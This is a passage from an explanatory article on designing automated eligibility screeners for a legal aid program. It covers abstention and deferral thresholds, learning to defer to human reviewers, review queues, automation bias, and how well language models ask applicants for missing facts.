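Probabilities this low are also hard to check. Since no later stage reviews the people a screener turns away, the program never learns how many of them qualified. To find out, it would have to interview a random sample of the people the screener wanted to reject. In a sample of 200, a true rate of 2.5% would produce about five qualified tenants and a rate of 5% about ten, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. Without such evidence, a program has little basis for automatically rejecting people because of a low estimate of p. Rejections in determinable cases do not have this problem, since they are based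 on a known fact.

### Putting a number on a wrong denial

The losses from wrong decisions are even harder to estimate than the probability. A wrong acceptance uses staff time, which has a price. A wrongly denied tenant may lose their home, and the program that makes the mistake does not bear that loss. The loss also varies, since a tenant who faces eviction on Friday has more to lose than one who wants a deposit back. Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning the same 10 to 1 cost ratio to all 15 datasets, which include data on breast lesions, diseased trees and particle physics. Their results show how the methods behave under that ratio, but not what a review is worth in any particular service.

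A rough estimate of the cost ratio is often enough. For the tenant with a 30% chance, rejecting is worse than abstaining if a wrong denial costs more than 1.67 times as much as a wasted interview, and worse than accepting if it costs more than 2.33 times as much. People who disagree about whether the ratio is 5 or 50 can therefore agree not to reject this tenant. Their disagreement matters for tenants with a chance between 1% and 10%, because the rejection threshold is 10% at a ratio of 5 and 1% at a ratio of 50. The acceptance threshold is 50% at either ratio because it depends only on the costs of a wasted interview and of abstaining.

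Some organisations will not want to put a number on the harm of a lost home. They can instead set a limit, such as a maximum error rate, and let the screener decide as many cases as it can within that limit. Hendrickx and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. But a limit still implies a judgment about how bad a wrong denial is. If abstaining is counted as half as bad as a wasted interview, and a program rejects everyone with less than a 10% chance of qualifying, it is treating a wrong denial as only five times as bad as a wasted interview. Working out this ratio is a useful check, because managers may have approved a threshold that assumes a ratio they would never write into a policy.

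### Who bears the cost of abstaining

In the calculations so far, the penalty for abstaining is the same for everyone. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that researchers usually make this assumption even though the penalty may vary in practice. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) points out that it could depend on which decision would have been correct. Waiting does little harm to a tenant who does not qualify, but every day of delay before Friday matters for one who does.

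Suppose abstaining costs 2 if the tenant qualifies and 0.25 if not. If the tenant has a 30% chance of qualifying, the expected cost of abstaining is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.775. Accepting costs 0.70, so it is now the better choice. A deadline is therefore a reason to send a doubtful case forward. A screener that uses one value of d for every applicant will hold back urgent cases too often.

Abstaining can also leave some groups worse off than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models that make a prediction only when their confidence is high enough. It used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models were known to rely on misleading cues. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-served group often barely improved, and it fell in a test on hair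 colour in photographs.

In one dataset of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. Abstaining at low confidence does not protect them if the model is confident that they are healthy.

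Abstaining can make a model less accurate on the cases it still decides. Suppose a model is right about 40 of 100 people in some group and abstains on the 55 it is least sure about. If it would have been right about 25 of those, it is right about only 15 of the remaining 45, and its accuracy drops from 40% to 33%. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric confidence patterns, abstaining more often raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

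Even groups for which a model's accuracy starts above 50% can fall further behind when it abstains. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised the models' accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. The models also did substantially worse for the worst-served group than hypothetical models that made the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spread them across people without regard to group.

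As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error in whichever group had the highest error, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. Accuracy became much more similar across groups, and abstaining then helped all of them, although small gaps remained on two datasets. For this method, the developer must know each person's group during training. A legal aid program may not have that information, and it may not know in advance which groups its screener will serve badly.

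The separate cut-offs in the more recent conformal studies are another partial remedy. They can protect people with a rare outcome or an incomplete record without retraining the model, but they often do so by making it abstain more. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy among the decided cases and left open whether it is fair for a model to abstain more often on one group than on another. This question matters for incomplete cases because some people find it harder to supply the facts. If one in ten tenants with a regular salary and four in ten with casual work cannot state their annual income, a screener that abstains on every such case will make casual workers wait four times as often as salaried ones. Because this could happen without any wrong decisions, a program would notice only if it recorded how many people in each group were left waiting and for how long.

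## Handing the case to a person

When a screener abstains, someone else has to decide the case, so the program needs a named reviewer and a fallback. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), an experiment with medical language models, counts a deferral as a non-decision and warns that inappropriate deferrals can delay care or add to clinicians' workload.

In the tenant example, abstaining carried a fixed loss of 0.5. Suppose 0.2 of this comes from staff time and the rest from the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly denies 5% of qualified applicants, the expected loss from these mistakes for a tenant with a 30% chance of qualifying is 0.3 × 0.05 × 20, or 0.3. This part of the loss depends on the tenant and the reviewer, but it is a constant in Chow's thresholds.

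### Who is more likely to be right

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to take the reviewer's mistakes into account, which they called learning to defer. The model learns from past cases to minimise the loss from whoever ends up deciding:

total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × loss from the model's decision + s × loss from the person's decision]

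Here s is 1 if the model passes the case to a person and 0 if it decides. The developer can add a penalty for each deferral. Madras and colleagues prove that if the person's loss is the same on every case, deferring is equivalent to the ordinary reject option. But people are usually better at some cases than others. In one of the paper's examples, a model is bad at detecting melanomas that have no pigment, so it would normally abstain on them. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

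Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all mistakes are equally bad and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer if the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. A model that is 70% sure should therefore decide if the reviewer gets only 65% of such cases right, and a model that is 90% sure should defer to a reviewer who gets 97% right. A screener that abstains whenever its confidence is below 80% would instead defer in the first situation and decide in the second.

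Mozannar and Sontag also explain why developers should account for the reviewer's strengths while training the model, rather than train it first and compare it with the reviewer afterwards. A simple model trained on everyone may do poorly on every group. If its training accounts for the reviewer's strengths, it can leave some groups to the reviewer and concentrate on the others. Their method treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give and learns all the answers together.

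For the tenant example, the expected loss from deferring becomes 0.2 + p, because 5% of 20 is 1. Deferring now has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 1% and 40%, instead of between 2.5% and 50%. A tenant with p = 45% should now go straight to an interview, because the expected loss is 0.55 with an interview and 0.65 with deferral. This assumes that the reviewer never wrongly accepts anyone and that the interview identifies every qualified tenant.

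### Evidence from medical screening

Madras and colleagues simulated their human decision-makers, whereas *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) used the recorded decisions of real clinicians. Its system, CoDoC, works alongside an existing diagnostic AI and uses only that AI's confidence score to decide whether to defer a case. It learns from past cases that include the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, and estimates at which scores the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. It defers new cases with those scores to a clinician and lets the AI decide the others.

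The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. Two people normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares this process with two settings of CoDoC, which deferred cases to it. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the process recalls for further tests, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall.

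| Process | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With CoDoC, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, but the specificity figures in the table imply a reduction of about 20%. Although CoDoC was not given the women's ages, it deferred more often for those over 70, for whom the AI was less accurate than the human reader.

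Deferral did not always help. In a test on chest X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems that select people for a tuberculosis test. It did not improve the other two, which were much more accurate than the radiologists. To check whether any rule based on confidence scores could have improved them, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases, and it still gained almost nothing. An organisation can run the same check on its own past cases before it pays for a review team.

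All these results come from historic records. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) states that the team did not test CoDoC in real clinical settings. The clinicians in the data were not working with a system that passed them only the difficult cases. A legal aid program would also struggle to assemble the training data, because it seldom learns which of its refusals were wrong.

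Later work has given mixed results. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate and the radiologists alone 91.9%. A standard learning-to-defer system, which chooses between the two for each case, was also 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect the dataset was too small for the system to learn when to defer.

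*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a prospective trial, with 31,301 women in Spain, of a simpler division of labour. The AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. Compared with standard double reading of the same women's examinations, this approach reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But it also increased recalls by 14.8%, more than the trial allowed.

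### When the reviewer has the same gaps

A reviewer who receives the tenant's one-sentence message knows no more than the screener did, whereas a radiologist who receives a deferred X-ray can see the whole image. *DoC* (2026) tested how much this matters with 60 emergency medical conversations. A model and a clinician certified as an emergency medical technician read each transcript in stages and could diagnose or wait for more of the conversation.

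After 30% of the conversation, the model was right in 70.0% of cases and the clinician in 61.7%. On complete conversations, the clinician was right in 90.0% and the model in 80.0%. These gaps are five and six conversations, and another clinician might have done better or worse. Still, the result suggests that a person may do better than the model only once most of the facts are available. Whoever reviews the tenant's case therefore needs a way to obtain the missing facts.

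A program may also have several reviewers, each better at some cases than others. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most earlier research covers one model and one person and learns the deferral rule from a fixed set of past decisions. The paper's method learns during operation which of several agents is good at which cases, while keeping each one within its long-run capacity. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert opinions needed to train such a system, which would matter to a program that has to pay for them.

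### A queue that grows by 300 a day

If a screener receives 1,000 cases a day and defers 40% of them, but the staff can review only 100, the backlog grows by 300 cases a day. If staff work through the cases in order, a tenant who joins the queue at the end of the first day waits three working days, and one who joins at the end of the fifth day waits 15. The program has to add reviewers or defer no more than 10% of cases.

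*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a deferral rule that accounts for the queue. Let M be the full loss from deferring one more case, including the delay to later cases, and let C be the loss from a wrong answer by the model. The system should defer only if the model's chance of being right is below 1 − M/C. If C is 10 and M is 1, it defers every case on which the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If a backlog raises M to 4, the threshold drops to 60%.

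Total waiting time can grow much faster than the queue. If reviewers finish one case per period, the cases in a queue of 10 wait a total of 55 periods, and those in a queue of 20 wait 210. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account was essential whenever reviewers could not keep up. But Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right and that each period of delay is equally harmful for every case, so their rule doesn't account for urgent cases, such as a tenant whose deadline is Friday.

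The program has only 100 reviews a day, so it should use them on the cases where they save the most. The table applies the deferral cost of 0.2 + p to the five tenants from the earlier example.

| Chance of qualifying | Best action without a review | Its cost | Cost of deferring | Saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Reject | 0.20 | 0.21 | None |
| 3% | Reject | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
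| 10% | Accept | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 30% | Accept | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 60% | Accept | 0.40 | 0.80 | None |

A review saves three times as much for the tenant at 10% as for the one at 30%, although the screener is less certain about the tenant at 30%. The saving is largest at about 4.8%, where accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss. If the review queue is full, tenants like the one at 30% should be the first to skip review and go straight to an interview.

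Capacity plans can also fail because the screener defers more cases than expected. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier program whose threshold was expected to flag 14% of patients, based on past data, but flagged 29% in use. Automating one step can also add work at another. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 50,000 women's records in which an AI replaced one of two human readers. This halved the number of human readings in the cases the AI could process, but the number of cases that needed arbitration by a pair of readers rose by 53%.

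If managers ask reviewers to work faster, the heavier workload may raise the error rate above 5%. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the reviewer's accuracy vary with the work already done and sets upper and lower limits on how much the system defers.

### When delay amounts to denial

Suppose 10% of qualified tenants lose their homes before anyone reviews their cases. For the tenant with a 30% chance of qualifying, this adds 0.3 × 0.10 × 20, or 0.6, to the expected loss from deferring. The reviewer's mistakes affect only the other 90% and add 0.27. With 0.2 for staff time, the total is about 1.1, compared with 0.7 for accepting. Accepting becomes the better choice once more than about 3.5% of qualified tenants lose their homes while waiting, provided that accepted tenants would get an interview in time.

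Critics can therefore object that deferral is denial by delay. A program that defers 400 people a day and reviews 100 may report very few refusals while most of those people get no help and have no decision to appeal. This objection is correct if the program lets the queue grow and records only its decisions. There are three ways to answer it, each with limits.

One option is to review the most urgent cases first. Chung and colleagues tested this at a public hospital in the United States that serves many uninsured patients. Software flagged women whose mammograms put them in roughly the top 10% for risk of breast cancer within a year. On certain days, the hospital offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if needed, further imaging the same day. Among flagged women who needed a biopsy, the median time from screening to biopsy was 20 days for those screened on these days and 59 days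 for those screened on other days. The other patients did not wait significantly longer.

The biopsy figures come from only 13 and 37 women, and the software missed eight of the 25 women whose cancers screening found. The hospital had also chosen the threshold to match its capacity. In a queue that grows by 300 cases a day, taking the most urgent cases first would leave the least urgent waiting indefinitely. In an incomplete case, the missing fact may be the deadline, as when a tenant does not mention a court date. The program should treat such a case as urgent until someone has checked.

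Another option is to set a deadline and a fallback for cases that staff haven't reviewed by then. If staff can review only 100 of 400 similar tenants in time, the program could accept the other 300 on Wednesday evening. The average loss would be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.7, or 0.65, which is slightly better than accepting everyone immediately. Closing those 300 cases instead would raise the average to about 4.6, so the choice of fallback matters far more here than the quality of the reviews. However, accepting the unreviewed cases requires enough interviewers. Otherwise, the queue just moves to the next stage.

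The program can also give provisional help to protect the applicant until the review. A legal aid office might offer a short call about how to respond to court papers, and a benefits office might make a temporary payment. If the call costs 0.1 per tenant, deferring would be better than accepting only if the call reduced the share of qualified tenants who lose their home while waiting from 10% to about 1.7%. A call on the day the court papers arrive might achieve that, but a general leaflet probably would not. Temporary payments can do more, but applicants who turn out not to qualify may have to repay them.

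### Reviewers who follow the machine

The assumed 5% error rate also depends on the reviewer judging each case independently. Suppose the screener displays "probably does not qualify" and the reviewer accepts this without checking for one tenant in five. The reviewer then wrongly denies 24% of qualified tenants (20%, plus 5% of the other 80%), and deferring the tenant with a 30% chance of qualifying costs 1.64. The program would pay for a human review and get a worse result than if it accepted everyone.

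Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A review screen would create the same problem if it let reviewers confirm the machine's suggestion with one click but required a written explanation for a different decision.

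Reviewers can also trust the AI too little. In the study by Warren and colleagues, pairs of readers overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Most of these cancers were found only later, between screening rounds or at the next one. For 36 of the 84 women with a recorded tumour location, the AI had not marked the cancer in the right place, so the readers had some reason for doubt. Overruling the AI also prevented many unnecessary recalls.

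Hiding the machine's prediction is one remedy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), a study based on wildlife conservation data, people judged cases much more accurately when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding predictions from clinicians partly offset the harm from inaccurate AI advice, but that clinicians made significantly more false negative errors when told that the AI had abstained. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. In a screener where a wrong denial is 20 times as bad as a wasted interview, that side effect could outweigh the benefit of hiding predictions.

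Reviewers can also decide first and see the AI's advice afterwards. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), earlier research found that this reduces overreliance, although people prefer designs that don't require it. Showing advice only where it helps may work even better. When Sun and colleagues let their system defer to a radiologist with or without AI guidance, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with radiologists handling 38% of the decisions. The system did just as well when it was given only the condition in question and not the X-ray. But Sun and colleagues combined the radiologists' answers into one average reader, so an individual might benefit less.

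When a case is incomplete, the reviewer mainly needs to know which facts the screener has and which are missing. With a note such as "Income not stated, court papers unknown", the reviewer can see what to find out, but a score such as "30% likely to qualify" makes a refusal more likely. The program can check how much its reviewers depend on the screener by occasionally giving them test cases with a known correct answer and a wrong hint.

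## Asking the applicant a question

The screener can often ask for the missing facts itself while the tenant is still on the website, instead of leaving them to a reviewer. Whether it should ask depends on how useful the answer would be and on what happens if the tenant doesn't reply.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists have a measure for this, the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models that can either question a user or act. In terms of costs, their definition is:

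value of a question = lowest expected cost now − average lowest expected cost after the answer − cost of asking

The screener calculates the middle term by finding the action with the lowest expected loss after each possible answer, then averaging those losses, weighted by how likely each answer is.

If the screener does not ask a question, its best action for the tenant with a 30% chance of qualifying is to abstain, which has an expected loss of 0.5. Suppose asking adds a loss of 0.1 for time and effort, and the answer establishes whether the tenant qualifies. The decision after the answer then has an expected loss of zero, so the question is worth 0.5 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the program has no reviewers, the best alternative to asking is to accept, which has an expected loss of 0.7, and the question is worth 0.6.

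Asking about a fact that isn't decisive has negative value because the answer can't reduce the expected loss from the decision. Even a decisive fact may not be worth asking for. If the tenant has a 95% chance of qualifying, accepting has an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than the loss from asking. With the losses in the tenant example, a question that settles the case is worth asking only if the chance of qualifying is between 0.5% and 90%.

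Most answers only shift the probability that an applicant qualifies. Suppose the screener can ask for the address of the tenant who has a 30% chance of qualifying. Of the tenants who send such a message, 30% live outside the city and can't qualify, and the rest have a 43% chance. The screener would reject the first group with no loss and abstain on the rest with a loss of 0.5 each, so the expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Asking adds a loss of 0.1, so the net reduction is 0.05.

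Suppose the screener could instead ask whether the tenant receives any benefits, and the answer splits tenants into two equal groups with chances of 56% and 4%. It would accept the first group, with an expected loss of 0.44, and still abstain on the second, with a loss of 0.5. The average is 0.47, so the answer reduces the expected loss by 0.03, but asking adds 0.1. The question still reduces entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, by 0.27 bits, compared with 0.19 for the address question. A screener that picked questions by how much uncertainty they remove would therefore wrongly choose the benefits question.

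*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the common practice of reducing uncertainty until it falls below a threshold. Its system, REVOIR, asks a question only if the expected improvement over acting immediately outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions the more they reasoned.

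A screener can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. The screener estimates the value of each possible question, asks the best one, updates the probability and repeats until no question has a positive value. Dong and colleagues had a language model carry out these steps for questions with a fixed set of answers, in tasks that included diagnosis and flight booking. The method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers had to tune for each task and each penalty for asking.

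Both methods consider only the value of the next question. A tenant's income and household size may affect the decision only when the screener knows both. A method that values each question separately could assign no value to either and stop asking. The program can avoid this by treating such a pair as a single question.

REVOIR also asks less often when the user can easily correct a wrong action afterwards. In screening, this reasoning applies only to acceptance, because no later stage reviews rejected applicants.

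### When the tenant does not answer

These methods assume that the user replies. If 20% of tenants never reply, and whether a tenant replies is unrelated to whether they qualify, the expected loss from asking is 0.1 plus 20% of the expected loss from the fallback.

| If the tenant does not answer | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0.1 + 0.2 × 6 | 1.30 |
| Accept | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.24 |
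| Send to human review | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.20 |

Accepting the tenant without asking has a loss of 0.70, and abstaining has a loss of 0.50. Asking the same question is therefore either the best option or worse than not asking, depending on what the program does when the tenant doesn't answer. Out of 1,000 such tenants, 200 would not answer, and 60 of those would qualify. A program that closes unanswered cases would turn away all 60, although nobody has found anything against them.

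If the screener rejects tenants who don't answer, asking beats abstaining only if fewer than about 7% of tenants fail to answer, and beats immediate acceptance only if fewer than 10% do. With a better fallback, asking can be worthwhile even if many more tenants fail to answer. If silence carries no information, the tenant's chance is still 30% at the reply deadline, so the best fallback is whatever was best before asking. Asking is then worthwhile if it costs less than the share of tenants who answer times the cost that an answer saves. Here that product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, four times the cost of the question.

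The expected loss of 0.2 for human review assumes a short queue. If 10% of qualified tenants lose their homes while waiting, the expected loss is about 1.1 for review and about 0.3 for asking with review as the fallback. Accepting tenants who don't reply is then the better fallback, at 0.24. The program also has to set the reply deadline early enough for a fallback to work. If it waits until Friday morning, only an immediate call is likely to help.

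Silence might be informative, because a tenant who has found another lawyer or realised that the program can't help has little reason to reply. But rejecting silent tenants would be better than reviewing their cases only if fewer than 2.5% of them qualified, which is fewer than five of the 200. About 300 of the original thousand tenants qualify, so almost all of them would have to answer.

Qualified tenants may instead be more likely than others to leave the question unanswered. If 40% of qualified tenants and 11% of the others fail to answer, about 20% are still silent overall, but 60% of the silent tenants qualify. Rejecting them would raise the cost of asking to 2.5. A program can check which situation applies by phoning a random sample of those who never replied.

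### Whether language models ask

The calculation also assumes that the screener asks the right question. Early tests suggested that language models were bad at this. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gave four models a patient's age, gender and main complaint, followed by a multiple-choice question about the case. When the models could question a simulated patient before answering, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they answered immediately from the initial information alone. GPT-3.5, for example, dropped from 45.6% to 42.2% on one of the two datasets, although GPT-4 improved.

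In most cases the models asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked for information missing from the patient's record, and these useless exchanges seem to have distracted it. Removing repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues got a larger gain, 22.3% over the simple prompt, by having the model explain and rate its confidence several times before each decision to ask or answer. This closed about half the gap to a model that had the whole record from the start.

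Those models are long out of date, and PSEBench, the June 2026 test on hospital incident reports, shows how much newer ones have improved. In each of its 5,074 cases, the model must decide whether Minnesota's rules require the hospital to report the event. Han and colleagues withheld facts that could change the answer in 1,362 cases. In one, a patient's heart stops ten minutes after an injection of promethazine. The hospital's duty to report depends on whether staff already had a warning that the drug was dangerous for this patient, and the shortened report leaves out that information. The model can query a simulated hospital record before it decides.

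The detection score in the table measures whether a model asks when facts are missing and refrains when they are not. The targeting score measures how well the model's questions matched the withheld facts, counting only the incomplete cases in which it asked. Both are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of correct targets that a model finds with the share of its attempts that are correct.

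| Model | Detection | Targeting | Incomplete cases with no question | Average questions per incomplete case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2 | 77.4 | 9.4% | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.4 | 77.6 | 12.0% | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.2 | 77.3 | 16.0% | 1.02 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 75.0 | 26.2% | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 71.6 | 40.2% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1 | 76.2 | 21.0% | 1.31 |
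| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 46.2% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.7 | 69.3 | 33.6% | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7 | 24.6 | 13.7% | 3.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.5 | 71.6 | 77.1% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 35.3 | 61.0 | 77.5% | 0.44 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 27.7 | 53.5 | 82.0% | 0.20 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 2.3 | 56.6 | 98.8% | 0.01 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.6 | 37.5 | 99.7% | 0.00 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.9% | 0.00 |

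The strongest models show what Han and colleagues call calibrated questioning. They usually ask one question, and it is usually relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's published scores imply that it asked a question in only about 5% of the cases that didn't need one. But when these models did ask, they didn't request about 30% of the withheld facts, so one question was sometimes too few.

Other models seldom asked questions. The three trained specifically for medicine almost never did, perhaps because that training rewards confident answers to complete questions. Their targeting scores mean little because they come from only a handful of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, asked indiscriminately. It asked four or more questions in 60% of incomplete cases, mostly about the wrong things, and judging by its scores, it also asked in about two-thirds of the cases where nothing was missing. This habit would burden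 applicants, and it has also appeared in tests of legal intake.

A buyer who looks only at how often the final answer is right could miss these differences. GPT-5 asked nothing in 26% of the incomplete cases, yet 89% of its verdicts on all incomplete cases were correct, so it must have guessed correctly by luck in many of the cases where it didn't ask.

PSEBench also contains 257 cases in which the rules either do not cover the event or contradict each other, so the right answer is "Uncertain". GPT-5.5 gave that answer in 66.5% of these cases and GPT-5 in 7.8%, with detection scores of 79.7 and 12.8. GPT-5 declared 72% of the events reportable. The two models perform similarly when facts are missing, so a model's good record of asking questions does not show that it will recognise a problem with the rules, and an organisation has to test the two abilities separately.

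Two patient safety experts agreed with the intended status of 87 of the 90 cases they reviewed. The simulated record is less realistic. It returns an exact answer whenever it contains the fact, whereas a real applicant may get tired, take offence or leave.

### What triage questions bring out

A patient has to remember and describe things that a hospital database would return directly. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) comes closer to that situation, although its patients are also language models. Its August 2026 test uses 4,041 emergency department visits. A model playing the triage clinician sees basic details, such as the patient's age and vital signs, and has ten rounds of questions to learn the rest. The simulated patient can reveal only facts from the real patient's record.

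All 11 models gathered facts at nearly the same pace for the first six rounds. They had 19–20% of what the patient could have told them after two rounds and 53–54% after six. The last four rounds added between 5 and 14 percentage points, compared with about 34 for the previous four. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, ended with the most facts, at 68.0%, compared with 66.1% for GPT-5.6 and 63.9% for Claude Fable 5. Facts about medical history and medication were harder to obtain, and no model got more than 56.5% of them.

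Later questions bring out less information, so a fixed number of questions will be too many for some patients. Zhu and colleagues warn that scoring models only on the facts they collect by the end would favour those that keep asking, so they capped the interview.

Collecting more facts also did not always make the urgency clearer. At several points in the interview, a separate statistical model used the facts collected so far to predict the patient's level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. After ten rounds, its predictions were more uncertain for GPT-5.6's interviews than for Qwen3.5-9B's, even though GPT-5.6 had collected slightly more facts, which fits the value-of-information argument.

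A model can ask good questions and still misjudge the answers. In a second experiment, every model read the same finished conversations and predicted the severity level. Each model rated between 34% and 62% of patients as less urgent than the hospital did, with GPT-5.6 at 37% and Claude Fable 5 at 41%. Among models with enough severe errors to compare, most were about as confident when they made a severe error as when they were right, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made severe errors, which could help a screener decide when to pass the patient to a nurse. The hospital's recorded level is itself a quick human judgment, so some of these disagreements may not be model errors.

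### Who drops out

Simulated patients always reply, so these tests can't show how many real people would give up when asked a question. A trial of an online form gives some idea. *Modifying income reporting on benefits applications*, a 2024 randomised trial by the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, covered 20,549 online applicants for food benefits whose households had income from more than one job. Half had to enter their total household income in one box, and half entered it job by job. In the first group 58.9% submitted the application, compared with 57.9% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

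About four in ten people who reached the income question therefore never finished the form. In the tenant example, closing unanswered cases is better than abstaining only if fewer than 7% of applicants fail to answer. The comparison is rough because these applicants also faced the rest of the form, and some may have left after learning that their income looked too high.

Some groups were more likely to leave than others. In earlier data from the same service, applicants with several jobs were 12.6 percentage points less likely to submit than those with one. Some may not have known what other people in their household earned, and others may have struggled to add up wages paid on different schedules. The job-by-job version was meant to make this easier, but it significantly reduced submissions from people on mobile phones and from those living alone.

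Going job by job also changed the answers. Applicants who did so reported $224 more income on average and were 3.5 percentage points more likely to exceed the limit. The Office of Evaluation Sciences could not tell whether they were remembering income that others forgot or overstating their income by mistake. A question that appears to settle a case may therefore lead to the wrong decision, so a screener should not treat a figure just above the limit as certain.

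Some questionnaires lose very few participants. In *Real-World Evidence Shows Gaps in Awareness, Medical Help-Seeking, and Diagnosis*, a study of period pain, 96.9% of people who answered the first question of a voluntary online survey finished it. After the first three questions, each question lost at most about 0.2% of participants, except the questions about contraception, which lost 0.4%. The participants were describing their own symptoms, needed no documents and had no benefit at stake.

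Losing a few applicants at each screen adds up on a long form. California's earlier online application for food benefits had 200 questions on 55 screens and took most of an hour, according to Code for America's *Success is measured in the people we serve*. Applicants could not save their progress or go back a page. If each screen had lost 1% of the people who reached it, 42% of applicants would have left before the end. The organisation's simplified version takes about eight minutes.

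The figures for legal aid are less precise. *Help-Seeker Intake Tool Interim Evaluation* (Fazio, 2019) describes the online intake of Justice Connect, an Australian legal charity. When its service for non-profit organisations first went online, only 10.7% of people who started the questions completed an application. After staff removed some of the screening questions, 17% did, and 44% of completed applications still led to the charity taking on a client. These completion rates don't separate people who gave up from people the tool screened out, but they suggest that some of the removed questions were not useful enough to justify the applicants lost to them.

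In the charity's tests, many users could not pick their legal problem from a long list of categories. Classifying the problem is the program's job, so no case should be lost because an applicant can't do it. The income and assets test caused more difficulty than any other step, and Fazio recommends letting casual workers enter an average or a range. The tenant paid in cash could then say "between $1,500 and $2,200 a month". The screener would not need the exact figure, because even the top of that range, $26,400 a year, is under the 2026 federal ceiling for a household of two.

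Distress makes questions harder to answer. Testers who had serious mental health problems or were using substances at the time had more trouble navigating the tool and were less willing to experiment with it. A tenant about to be evicted may be in a similar state. Legal vocabulary is another obstacle, even for people answering in their first language, and one user preferred the phone because of it. "Have you been served with an unlawful detainer?" will get fewer useful answers than "Did you get papers from a court?" People who don't speak the form's language well need translated questions or an interpreter.

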